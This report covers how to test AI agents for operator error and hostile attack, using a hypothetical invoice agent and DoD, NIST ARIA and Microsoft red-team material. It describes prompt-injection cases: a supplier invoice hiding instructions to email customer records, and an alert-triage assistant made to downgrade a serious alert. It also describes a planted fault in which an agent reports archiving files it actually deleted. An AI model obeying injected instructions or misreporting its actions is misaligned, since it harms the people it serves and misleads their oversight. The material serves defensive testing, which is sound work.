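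### A score weighted by frequency

Transcripts can also show how often each error occurs, which a team needs to know to combine its results. To get the overall success rate, the team multiplies the success rate for each kind of session by that kind's share of all sessions, then adds the products. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Kind of session | Share of sessions | Success rate | Contribution |
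|---|---|---|---|
| No operator error | 70% | 90% | 63.0 points |
| Operator omits a key fact | 20% | 72% | 14.4 points |
| Operator names the wrong target | 10% | 45% | 4.5 points |
| All sessions | 100% | 81.9% | 81.9 points |

The score would have been 90% with perfect operators, so operator errors lowered it by 8.1 points. Omitted facts account for 3.6 of those points and wrong targets for 4.5, although wrong targets are only half as common. If the two problems are equally hard to fix, the team should start with wrong targets.

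The result depends heavily on the shares. If new employees make no error in only 50% of sessions, omit a fact in 30% and name the wrong target in 20%, the same agent would score 75.6%. A team that took its shares from experienced staff would overestimate how well the agent will do with beginners.

The score also counts all failures equally. Two agents could both score 81.9% even if, when the operator names the wrong folder, one permanently deletes current invoices in 4% of those sessions and the other in 0.2%. If operators make this mistake in 10% of sessions and neither agent deletes current invoices in the rest, the first will cause 40 such losses in 10,000 sessions and the second will cause 2.

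It is safer to report severe harm as a separate rate and set a limit on it that no gain in average success can offset. Subtracting a penalty for each severe loss wouldn't fully solve the problem, because an agent could make up for the penalty with better results on easy work. For example, raising success in error-free sessions from 90% to 92% adds 1.4 points to the overall score, which could hide a rise in permanent deletions.

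Measuring that rate requires a different mix of sessions. If the team runs 1,000 sessions in their natural proportions, the operator will name the wrong target in only 100, and an agent that deletes invoices in 0.2% of such sessions has an 82% chance of deleting none. The team should inject the error into many more sessions and correct for its real frequency afterwards. If 1,500 sessions with the wrong target produce no permanent deletion, the team can be about 95% confident that the true deletion rate for that error is below 0.2%, provided the sessions resemble those of real operators.

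## Testing with people at different levels of training

When a team checks its simulated users against people, the result depends heavily on which people it recruits. A company could easily test its invoice agent on the staff who helped build it. They know that the agent misreads "old", so they word their requests to avoid the problem, perhaps without realising. They also know where the stop button is, so the test won't reveal that the user guide doesn't mention it.

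### Why expert participants inflate results

Suppose 80% of an agent's future users are beginners who catch 40% of its errors, and the other 20% are experts who catch 80%. Together they will catch 48% of the errors. If 2% of the agent's outputs are wrong, users will miss an error in about 1.04% of outputs. Testing with experts alone would give an estimate of 0.4%.

A test with experts can also miss a problem completely. If 20% of beginners confuse two buttons but only 1% of experts do, the error has about a 14% chance of appearing at least once in a test with 15 experts, compared with about 96% in a test with 15 beginners.

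The team should test experts as well as beginners, because experts make more of the slips that come from routine. It should either recruit the two groups in their real proportions or report each group's results separately and weight them.

ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report on a 2021 workshop at the University of Maryland, points out that US law defines operational testing of military equipment partly as finding out whether the equipment is fit for use in combat by "typical military users". The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says testers should assess the quality of training on representative service members, not on engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews.

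### Recruiting and training the participants

A team can start by listing everyone who will instruct, supervise or set up the system, then recruit from each group. For the invoice agent, the list includes the administrator who chooses its permissions as well as the office workers who use it. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2020), the representative users in cybersecurity tests can likewise include administrators and help-desk staff.

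Volunteers tend to be more interested in technology than their colleagues. If the employer will eventually require everyone to use the agent, the team should draw names at random from the staff list and record who declines. It should not screen out people who read slowly, type badly or distrust AI, unless the employer will also exclude them from the real job.

Participants should get only the training that users will get in practice. If new employees will watch a ten-minute video, a test that starts with an hour of personal coaching won't show how well the video prepares them. Researchers also shouldn't give help during the test that users won't have at work. If a participant asks "where do I click?", the team should count the question as a failure of the interface or the training.

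People also forget what they learn. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its 2016 human factors guidance for medical devices, accepts a break of about an hour between training and testing in some cases, but recommends a day or more where forgetting could cause harm. Even a day may be too short for testing people who operate an AI agent, because an employee might learn how to stop the agent in January and first need to do it in June.

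A team that can't wait five months could test some participants the next day and others after four weeks. It should assign people at random. Testing the same people twice would make it hard to separate the effects of forgetting from those of practice, because the first test also teaches them something.

### An experiment with three levels of training

Comparing existing beginners with existing experts doesn't show what training achieves, because people who become experts may have been more careful or more interested from the start. To measure the effect of training, the team has to assign it at random. For the invoice agent, the groups could be:

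- No training: participants see only what the product itself shows a new user.
- Standard training: they also watch the employer's ten-minute video.
- Extended training: they watch the video, then spend two hours practising with an agent that sometimes makes mistakes.

If the extended group does best, the cause could be the practice with mistakes or the two extra hours with the agent. A fourth group, with two hours of practice on an agent that works correctly, would distinguish between these explanations.

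Every participant then does the same realistic tasks, some of which contain planted faults. In one task, the agent's plan might list the wrong folder, which a careful reader would notice before approving it. In another, the agent could start deleting current invoices after the participant has approved something else, so the participant would have to stop it. In a third, it could report that it had archived files it had deleted. These faults should differ from the ones in the extended training, or the test would mainly measure whether people remember particular examples.

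Most tasks should contain no fault. They let the team count false alarms, and they keep participants from expecting trouble every time.

| Measure | What to record in the invoice test |
|---|---|
| Operator errors | Each missing fact, wrong folder or unread approval, by type |
| Detection | Share of planted faults noticed, and false alarms on sound work |
| Time to intervene | Seconds from the first visible sign of a fault to an effective stop |
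| Recovery | Whether the participant restored the files, and how long it took |
| Harm | Current invoices still missing at the end |

The team needs all five, because training can improve one without improving the others.

Time to intervene is easy to misreport. If 10 of 20 participants stop the agent after an average of 15 seconds and the other 10 never stop it, the 15-second average describes only the 10 who stopped it. It's safer to report the share of participants who stopped the agent within a fixed time limit. The limit should reflect how quickly the agent does damage, since an agent that deletes 50 files a second will have deleted 750 after 15 seconds.

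### Participants' safety and the effect of being watched

The agent should work on copies of the invoices, in an environment that can't reach the real ones. Someone also has to test that separation before the first session, since Anthropic's evaluation incidents came from a connection that nobody had checked. If the test uses physical equipment, such as a vehicle, a safety observer should be able to take over, and the team should decide in advance what conditions will stop the test.

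When researchers plant faults in a system's outputs, participants don't know which outputs are false. Researchers can tell them beforehand that the system may make mistakes, without revealing which ones, and should explain every planted fault afterwards. Someone who leaves a study of a medical chatbot believing its wrong advice about chest pain could come to harm. Employees should also be able to refuse to take part, and their managers shouldn't see individual scores, or people will reasonably treat the study as a performance review.

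People often behave differently when they know someone is observing them. They may read every approval prompt because they suspect the study is about the prompts, which would make the agent look safer than it is. The bias can also go the other way, because participants may be less careful with a practice folder than with their own work.

Researchers can reduce the first effect by describing the study in general terms, as Anthropic did when it tested reactions to dangerous commands. Longer studies also help, because people probably can't stay unusually vigilant for weeks. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI's real-world effects, describes field testing as observing people under semi-controlled conditions over several sessions. Asking participants to think aloud helps explain their errors but also makes them more deliberate, so it belongs in a separate session from the one that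 measures error rates.

ARLIS suggests collecting data passively inside applications already in use, which doesn't interrupt the operator. The team could then compare, for example, how long people spend on an approval prompt in the study and in ordinary work. If they spend 12 seconds in the study and 2 in ordinary work, the study has probably overestimated how often they catch faults. Passive records can't replace planted faults, however, because nobody knows how many real faults went unnoticed.

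### How many participants

If a share p of users make an error, the chance that it appears at least once among n participants is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 15 participants and an error that 10% of users make, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%, so the team has roughly a one in five chance of missing the error.

Seeing no errors is also weaker evidence of a low error rate than it looks. If the true error rate were 18%, a test with 15 participants would still show no errors about 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 18%. The formula for this bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of participants.

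| Participants | Chance of seeing a 10% error | Chance of seeing a 1% error | Upper bound if none seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 45% |
| 15 | 79% | 14% | 18% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 45% | 4.9% |
| 300 | Almost 100% | 95% | 1.0% |

The FDA's 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users in the final test of a device. It cites research by Laura Faulkner, who took repeated samples from 60 people using a piece of office software. Samples of 15 revealed 97% of the known problems on average, and every sample revealed at least 90%. This is consistent with the 79% figure because Faulkner measured the share of all known problems found, and many of those problems were common enough for almost any sample of 15 to reveal them.

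The FDA regards this kind of test as mainly qualitative. Investigators watch each error, ask the participant what happened and decide whether the design needs to change. Fifteen people per group is a sensible number for that purpose, but far too few to show that a dangerous error is rare. A manufacturer that reports "no errors in 15 sessions" has shown only that fewer than about one user in five is likely to make such an error.

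Comparing levels of training takes more people again. Suppose people with standard training catch 40% of planted faults, and the team wants to know whether extended training raises this to 60%. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 94.1

The team would need 95 people per group, or 285 for three groups, if each person were tested on one fault. Testing each person on four faults reduces the number, though not to a quarter, because someone who misses one fault is more likely to miss another. If the correlation between a person's results is 0.3, the number needed is 95 × (1 + 3 × 0.3) ÷ 4, or about 45 per group.

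Giving each person more faults also makes faults more common than in real use, and participants who have caught two will start looking for a third. Spreading the four faults across several weeks of work would reduce this effect but cost more. A team with little money might do better to drop the untrained group and enlarge the other two, unless untrained people will use the product.

### Estimating human error with SPAR-H

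A team that can't test every error might first estimate which ones are most likely. Nuclear engineers have methods for this. One of them is SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and set out in a 2005 manual. An analyst using it goes through three steps:

1. Classify the task. Diagnosis, which means working out what is happening and what to do, has a base error probability of 0.01. Action, which means carrying out a step, has one of 0.001.
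2. Rate eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the interface, fitness for duty and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, which is 1 for normal conditions and higher for worse ones.
3. Multiply the base probability by all the multipliers. If three or more conditions are worse than normal, apply a correction that keeps the result below 1.

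Suppose a supervisor must work out that the invoice agent is deleting files and not archiving them. She has little training, is under high stress and has a poor interface. For diagnosis, the manual's multipliers for these conditions are 10, 2 and 10, which combine to 200. Multiplying 0.01 by 200 gives 2, which can't be a probability, so the analyst applies the correction:

(0.01 × 200) ÷ (0.01 × (200 − 1) + 1) = 2 ÷ 2.99 ≈ 0.67

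The correction is to multiply the odds instead of the probability. A base rate of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying those by 200 gives 200 to 99, or about two failures for every success.

With normal training, only two conditions would be worse than normal, and the estimate would fall to 0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.20. Improving the interface to normal would have the same effect. Relieving the stress instead would also leave two bad conditions, so the correction would no longer apply, but the estimate would rise to 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1. This is absurd, because it means that reducing the supervisor's stress would make her certain to fail. Applying the correction anyway gives a more believable 0.50, but the exact figures deserve little trust when several conditions are bad.

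SPAR-H isn't calibrated for AI either. Its numbers were chosen for nuclear plants and draw on earlier methods for the same industry. In those plants, qualified crews follow written procedures and the instruments fail in known ways. The manual's "low" rating for training covers people with less than six months' experience, which would include most users of a new AI product. None of the eight conditions describes a system that explains a wrong answer fluently, or one whose behaviour changes with an update.

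The limited evidence from AI suggests that SPAR-H's multipliers may not transfer. Its multipliers for low and high training are 10 and 0.5, a 20-fold difference. In Dratsch's mammogram experiment, the odds of failing to correct a wrong suggestion were only about 3.4 times as high for inexperienced radiologists as for very experienced ones. The comparison is loose, since even the inexperienced participants were radiologists. Still, a team should use SPAR-H to decide what to test first, and replace its multipliers with measured rates as soon as it has them.

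### What the Pentagon asks of testers

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has a framework for testing how people and AI systems work together. It covers 13 concepts, arranged around a military model of decision-making in which a person observes, orients, decides and acts. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook summarises what testers should do about each. The ones most relevant to under-trained operators are:

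| Concept | What testers should do |
|---|---|
| Mental models | Check how well operators can predict what the system will do |
| Boundary awareness | Evaluate what operators know about the system's limits |
| Situational awareness | Use measures beyond the operators' own reports |
| Trust and reliance | Compare operators' trust with the system's performance in different conditions |
| Workload | Measure normal workload, and abnormal workload within safety limits |
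| Training quality | Assess it on representative service members |

The remaining concepts are usability, the division of work between person and machine, unexpected behaviour when systems interact, the system's explanations, and three aspects of the information the system provides.

Testing whether operators know a system's limits can reveal under-training before it causes an accident. A few questions could have revealed George McGee's mistaken belief that Autopilot would "avoid crashes." But operators who know a limit may not act on it under pressure, so a quiz can't replace tests with planted faults. Testing representative operators after training shows whether they perform well enough, but measuring how much the training contributed requires an untrained comparison group.

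The guidebook also recommends testing systems with operational users "early and often", and considering further evaluations of both the system and its users after deployment. One reason is that people often become less engaged in their work as AI takes over tasks. Training should also continue after deployment, and should be updated when the AI's behaviour changes.

Parts of this guidance for government test teams are hard to carry out. According to the framework, several concepts need new survey scales, and no ready-made measures exist for explanations or emergent behaviour. It advises testers not to commit to measuring situational awareness without adequate resources. The first edition of the guidebook leaves a fuller treatment of generative AI to later editions. A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), acknowledges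 that the department's measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, has tried combining several kinds of test on the same AI products in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels: model testing to confirm what a product can do, red teaming to stress it, and field testing to find out how people normally use it.

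*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application performed one or more of three tasks: discussing television series without revealing spoilers, planning meals around dietary needs, or planning travel. These tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. A spoiler, for example, represented private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

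NIST (2025) published its instructions to testers with the results, and they show how the levels differed. Model testing used fixed prompts, including a request for hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for someone with a nut allergy. Red teamers had to "break" the application's guardrails, its rules about what to share and withhold. Field testers first chatted about any topic they liked, then used each application until they felt they had the information they needed. They then rated its accuracy and helpfulness, and said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

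Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that the red teamers came from an open competition in September and October 2024. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enter, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers specifically invited people with relevant expertise, such as AI researchers and cybersecurity professionals, and chose the team for a later event from the 30 highest scorers. This method is good for finding people who can break a system, but it would be a poor way to choose participants for a test of ordinary errors, where the highest scorers are the least informative.

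*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for three of the applications, based on 196 sessions and on questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Trained annotators also judged the conversations separately. All scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk that the application doesn't do its job reliably.

| Application | Model testing, annotators | Red teaming, annotators | Red teaming, users | Field testing, annotators | Field testing, users |
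|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 3.52 | 2.24 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.34 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications because each did a different task. Within each row, though, the results differ between levels of testing, and model testing alone would have been misleading. The travel planner looked almost flawless on fixed prompts but worse when people used it.

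The meal planner shows the opposite pattern. Annotators found serious problems in its answers to the fixed prompts, but field testers were fairly satisfied. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems the annotators spotted, which would be over-reliance. They also suggest that the application may handle single automated prompts badly, or that the prompts didn't resemble real meal planning. The high scores came from small samples, so chance may also have contributed.

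Annotators reported more risk than users in five of the six cases where both judged the same kind of session. The result is consistent with ordinary users overlooking errors, but the two groups answered different questions. NIST did not match those questions to the quality it wanted to measure until after the testing, and it plans to do so beforehand next time.

The annotators' judgements weren't perfectly reliable either. Of 964 initial judgements on whether an application had violated a guardrail, 185 were "yes", 445 were "no" and 111 were "unable to determine"; the rest had no determination. Of the yes-or-no judgements, 29% were "yes". In a smaller set that NIST labels "calibrated", the figure was 49 out of 267, or 18%. The sets may cover different conversations, but the gap is a reason to check how consistently annotators apply the rules before using their judgements to assess users.

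All field testers received the same written instructions, so the pilot can't show how training affects the results. A team could adapt the design by giving field testers different levels of training and planting the same faults in every group's sessions. The team would then know which faults each participant could have noticed, and wouldn't have to infer missed errors from disagreements between users and annotators.

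## Testing operator error and hostile attack in one programme

A company that has tested its invoice agent with ordinary staff still has to test it against attackers, who may want its customer records or just want to do damage. Both tests can use the same agent, files and tasks, but they measure different things, so a good result in one is weak evidence about the other.

### Average loss and worst loss

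Let u be something a user might do, P(u) the share of sessions in which users do it, and L(u) the average loss that follows. The risk from operator error is the sum over everything users do:

operator-error risk = Σ P(u)L(u)

An attacker chooses whatever does the most damage, however rarely it occurs in ordinary work. Attack testing therefore looks for the largest loss among the inputs the attacker can produce:

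attack risk = max L(u)

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| What the operator does | Share of sessions | Average loss | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a clear request | 90% | $0 | $0 |
| Makes a vague request | 9.99% | $50 | $5.00 |
| Uses a phrase that leads the agent to delete the archive | 0.01% | $20,000 | $2.00 |
| All sessions | 100% | | $7.00 |

Suppose an attacker can also hide an instruction in a supplier's invoice that makes the agent email him the customer records, which would cost the company $50,000. No employee would do this by accident, so P(u) is zero and the attack adds nothing to the $7 average.

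If engineers made the agent ask about vague requests, and this cut the average loss from such requests to $10, operator errors would cost $3 per session instead of $7. The worst attack would still cost $50,000. If they blocked the hidden instruction instead, the worst attack would cost less, but operator errors would still cost $7 per session.

A low maximum loss would settle both the operator-error and the hostile-attack questions, because the average loss can't exceed the maximum. But a red team learns only the worst loss it managed to cause, and the true maximum may be higher. Operators can also do things that an outside attacker can't, such as giving the agent permission to delete files.

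The maximum also needs a limit on the attacker's resources. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical and experimental work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. An attacker with unlimited time could therefore get almost anything out of a model, so it is more useful to test what an attacker can achieve with a stated amount of access, time and money. Security teams aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it.

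Attackers can also retry. If a harmful input works 1% of the time, an operator who types it once has a 1% chance of causing harm, while an attacker who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Searching for rare catastrophic errors

The phrase that deletes the archive accounts for $2 of the $7 average loss, although operators use it in only one session in 10,000. A test of 1,000 ordinary sessions has a 90% chance of missing it. If that happened, the team would estimate the average loss at about $5 and not know that the archive was at risk. The team would need to test about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing the phrase at least once.

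It's more efficient to search for such errors deliberately, as an attacker would, but using only wording that an honest operator might choose. The team could start from real requests, have a language model vary them, and keep the variations that bring the agent closer to a severe loss. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* describes this kind of search.

The search finds L(u) but not P(u), so the team has to estimate P(u) by looking for similar requests in its logs. If it finds none in 100,000 sessions, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 100,000. At $20,000 each, such errors would add at most 60 cents to the average loss per session. The company may still decide to prevent them, because losing the archive once could put it out of business.

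### Red teams that play honest users

Microsoft's AI Red Team already tests for both operator error and hostile attack. By October 2024 it had completed over 80 operations covering more than 100 products. It describes each case by the system, the actor, the steps the tester took, the weakness that made the failure possible and the impact. The actor can be a scammer or a typical chatbot user who runs into a failure by accident.

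In one benign case, the team tested an image generator for gender bias. Testers wrote prompts that described people in everyday situations without specifying gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss in a conference room. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. The case study doesn't report how many images followed the stereotype, so it is more useful as an example of the method than as evidence about the size of the bias.

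Leaving out the gender is hardly an operator error, since nobody needs to specify it to use an image generator safely, but the same method can test for operator errors. A team could send the invoice agent the same vague request 50 times and count how often it deletes the wrong files.

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that the same harmful content is probably worse when it reaches an innocent user than when it reaches a malicious one. They don't explain why, but the innocent user didn't want the content and may not recognise it as a failure. Innocent prompts are presumably also much more common. Bullwinkel and colleagues complain that most AI safety research nevertheless assumes a hostile user.

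Even Microsoft's format doesn't fit honest users well. In another case, testers played people in distress, including some who mentioned self-harm, to see how a chatbot would respond. The case study lists "defense evasion" among the tactics, although a distressed user isn't trying to evade anything.

Ready-made software may fit them even less well. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) evaluated 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly on an AI system. Each tool has a built-in threat model, a set of assumptions about who is using the system, what could go wrong and who would be harmed. CSET gives the example of a tool that tries to trick a company's AI assistant into emailing confidential data to an attacker. That tool would not fully represent the risk that the same assistant destroys digital infrastructure on its own while working for honest users.

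A company that runs an attack tool and finds no problems may still know very little about how its agent handles vague requests. NVIDIA's Garak, for instance, concentrates on prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text to make a model ignore its earlier instructions. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is more adaptable, but the team has to supply its own test data and write code. People who know ordinary users best, such as trainers and support staff, may struggle to do this.

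Scoring is another difficulty. Over half of the tools use an AI model to judge the results, and CSET found none with explicit infrastructure for human scoring. An AI judge can recognise a leaked password from the transcript alone. But whether the invoice agent deleted the right files depends on what the office worker meant, which the transcript may not include. The team should write down what she wants before the test and check the remaining files against it.

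CSET didn't count how many of the tools can represent an honest user, so it's unclear how common this gap is.

### DoD Manual 5000.101

The Pentagon requires both kinds of test for some of its AI systems. DoD Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational testers must evaluate:

- the instructions and resources that users receive for operating and maintaining the system;
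- users' ability to recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it before it affects the mission;
- how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was designed for.

Live-fire testing examines, among other things, how well a system survives hostile action. It must include attacks by data poisoning (manipulating the data used to train or test a model), evasion (deceiving the system), interrogation (questioning it to obtain information) and extraction (retrieving specific information).

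The manual connects operator error and hostile attack by requiring test plans to account for "inadvertent or malicious data poisoning". But its glossary defines data poisoning as a type of attack. A tester who relied on the glossary might not test what happens when an administrator accidentally retrains a model on the wrong files.

Operational testers must also consider a system's ability to survive attack. But the manual has no instruction to compare trained and untrained operators during an attack. An older Department of Defense instruction came closer, because it listed operators, their training and cyber threats among the elements that a realistic cybersecurity test may include. DoDI 5000.98 has since replaced it for operational testing, according to *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E).

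The manual's biggest limitation is that it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results) until test procedures for them mature. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It could therefore apply to a model that identifies aircraft on radar, but not to a chatbot or an agent built on a language model.

Nothing appears to have replaced the AI manual. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list under the department's new name, includes changes made as late as 10 July 2026 and still shows the manual with its original date and no amendments. *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) is a separate manual on cyber testing during development. A revision could come soon, because the department told Congress's audit office, the GAO, in March 2026 that it planned to revise its weapon-system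 test policies by the end of the year. The GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), which records this plan, doesn't name the AI manual.

The Pentagon is meanwhile adopting the systems that the manual excludes. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that officials announced the two additions on 31 August. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in their commentary, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, that a strategy released in January requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law.

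Kane and Chaudhry argue that the department hasn't matched this speed with enough staff or infrastructure for evaluation. They want more investment in training, because operators may defer too readily to a fluent recommendation with precise coordinates. They also warn that if testing is hurried and nobody knows how a model fails, operators may instead learn to distrust it and stop using it.

### When an error and an attack combine

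Some attacks need an operator's mistake to succeed. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains hidden instructions for the agent to send the customer list to an outside address. The agent adds the email to its plan and asks the office worker to approve it. If she has learned to look for actions she didn't request, she will probably refuse. Otherwise she may assume the email is a normal part of filing invoices.

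An earlier set-up error can make the same attack worse. The hidden text can expose the customer list only if the administrator gave the agent access to it. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a similar chain, in which a scammer's email makes an AI assistant show its user a malicious link. The harm depends on whether the user clicks the link and where it leads.

A two-by-two test measures how much the two causes add to each other. The team tests trained and untrained operators, each with and without an attack. These success rates are illustrative:

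| | Normal conditions | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained operators | 95% | 85% |
| Untrained operators | 90% | 60% |

With trained operators, the attack lowers the success rate by 10 points. Without an attack, the lack of training lowers it by 5. A company that ran only those two comparisons might add the losses together to predict how untrained operators would do under attack:

95 − 10 − 5 = 80%

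The real figure is 60%, so the separate tests underestimate it by 20 percentage points. Statisticians call this an interaction, which means the effect of one cause depends on whether the other is present.

The size of the interaction depends partly on how the team combines the losses. If the team multiplied the odds of success instead of adding percentage points, it would predict a success rate of about 73%, and the gap would be 13 points. It should therefore report all four success rates as well as the interaction.

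The table also shows that training raises the success rate by 5 points in normal conditions and 25 under attack. If only 1% of sessions involve an attack, training improves the overall success rate by 5.2 points, barely more than the 5 points in normal conditions. But a failure under attack may cost far more than an ordinary one. If it costs 1,000 times as much, most of the money that training saves will come from that 1% of sessions.

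Training won't always matter more under attack. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes an AI assistant that sorts security alerts for human analysts. An attacker plants instructions in material the assistant later reads, causing it to downgrade a serious alert so that no analyst receives it. Training would help analysts catch that alert only if it taught them to check some of the low-priority ones as well. In this case the company would do better to change how the assistant treats outside material.

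A combined test would need about 100 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point interaction, assuming these success rates, a 5% significance level and one session per person. A smaller team could run only the two groups under attack, with about 47 people in each to detect the 25-point difference. It wouldn't learn how large the interaction was, but it would learn whether untrained staff can use the system safely under attack.

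### A combined test plan

The programme could have three parts, or "arms", that share a set of scenarios.

| Arm | Who takes part | How they choose inputs | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator error | Representative users and calibrated simulated users | By their frequency in real use, plus a search for rare severe errors | Average loss and rate of severe harm |
| Attack | Red team with stated access and time | Adaptively, keeping whatever works | Worst loss found and the effort it took |
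| Combined | Trained and untrained users, with and without an attack | Ordinary tasks, with attacks that the red team has prepared | Success rate and losses in each of the four groups |

In a shared scenario, the agent has the same files, permissions and tools in every arm, and the team measures harm the same way. For the invoice clear-out, the agent would get a vague request in the first arm and an invoice with a hidden instruction in the second. In the combined arm, operators would get the same task with that invoice in the folder. The participants shouldn't know which sessions include an attack.

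Sharing scenarios also lets the two teams use each other's findings. If an honest user's wording makes the agent delete the archive, the red team can check whether an attacker could plant that wording in an email. When the red team finds a harmful input, the operator-error testers can search the logs for similar messages from honest users.

Testing for operator error and testing for hostile attack each need an amount of time fixed in advance. Otherwise one dramatic break-in could use up the time set aside for ordinary errors, or a long list of minor errors could leave too little time to search for attacks.

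The arms also need separate scoring rules. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would count a model error as a successful attack only if there is a defined threat model, a feasible path for the attacker, observable behaviour by the AI and harm to one of the system's objectives. If the agent deletes current invoices after a vague request, the operator-error arm should count the deletion when the request was foreseeable, while the attack arm should count it only when an attacker could have caused it.

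The team shouldn't combine the arms' results into one score, because nobody knows how often attacks will occur. Besides a limit on severe harm, it could set limits on the average loss and on the loss an attacker can cause with the stated resources. The company would deploy the agent only if it stayed within all three limits and untrained staff did well enough under attack.

The tests are worth repeating whenever the model or interface changes, because a fix for one problem can worsen another. An extra approval prompt, for example, may stop some attacks but increase approval fatigue. When testing Microsoft's Phi-3 models, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that larger models were generally better at following users' instructions. This should help honest operators, but the researchers warn that it may also make a model easier to manipulate with malicious instructions. A company that tested only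 for operator error might choose the more obedient model without noticing that it may be more vulnerable to attack.

Few companies can recruit 400 people for every update. A cheaper schedule would run the automated scenarios from the first two arms after every change. The team would repeat the human tests when the interface changes significantly or the automated results shift by more than an agreed amount. A small change to the wording of a warning could affect people but not a simulated user, so a brief test with a few people is worthwhile whenever the screen changes.

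### Whether benign testing dilutes security work

Security specialists may object that testing for operator error will distract them. If a red team has 1,000 hours and spends 300 of them testing vague requests, it has 30% less time to find the one weakness that an attacker needs. Ordinary errors also come to light through complaints and support calls, whereas a careful attacker tries to remain unnoticed. Testers can also easily produce hundreds of minor benign failures, which engineers then have to sort through before they reach the serious attacks.

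Microsoft's red team concentrated on security in 2021. It has increasingly tested for harmful content since then while continuing to test for data theft and leaked passwords, so one team can do both. But Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report whether the team found fewer security flaws because of the broader testing. They say that the growing number of products and the wider scope of testing made fully manual testing impractical, so the team built software to automate part of the work.

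The objection is strongest if the same few experts have to do everything, but much of the operator-error arm needs different skills. Usability researchers, trainers and support staff can write realistic mistakes and watch how people respond, while security specialists attack the system. The specialists' extra work would be mainly in the combined arm, where they can reuse attacks they have already developed. Some remedies also address both operator error and attack. For example, removing the agent's right to delete files protects the company from both a user's vague request and an attacker's hidden instruction.

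If the budget can't cover all the tests, the company should start with the most likely source of serious harm. An agent that reads emails from strangers and has access to customer records needs attack testing first, while one that handles only internal files and takes instructions from new employees needs testing for operator error first. The combined arm can wait unless the system relies on its operator to stop an attack, as an agent does when it asks an office worker to approve its emails.
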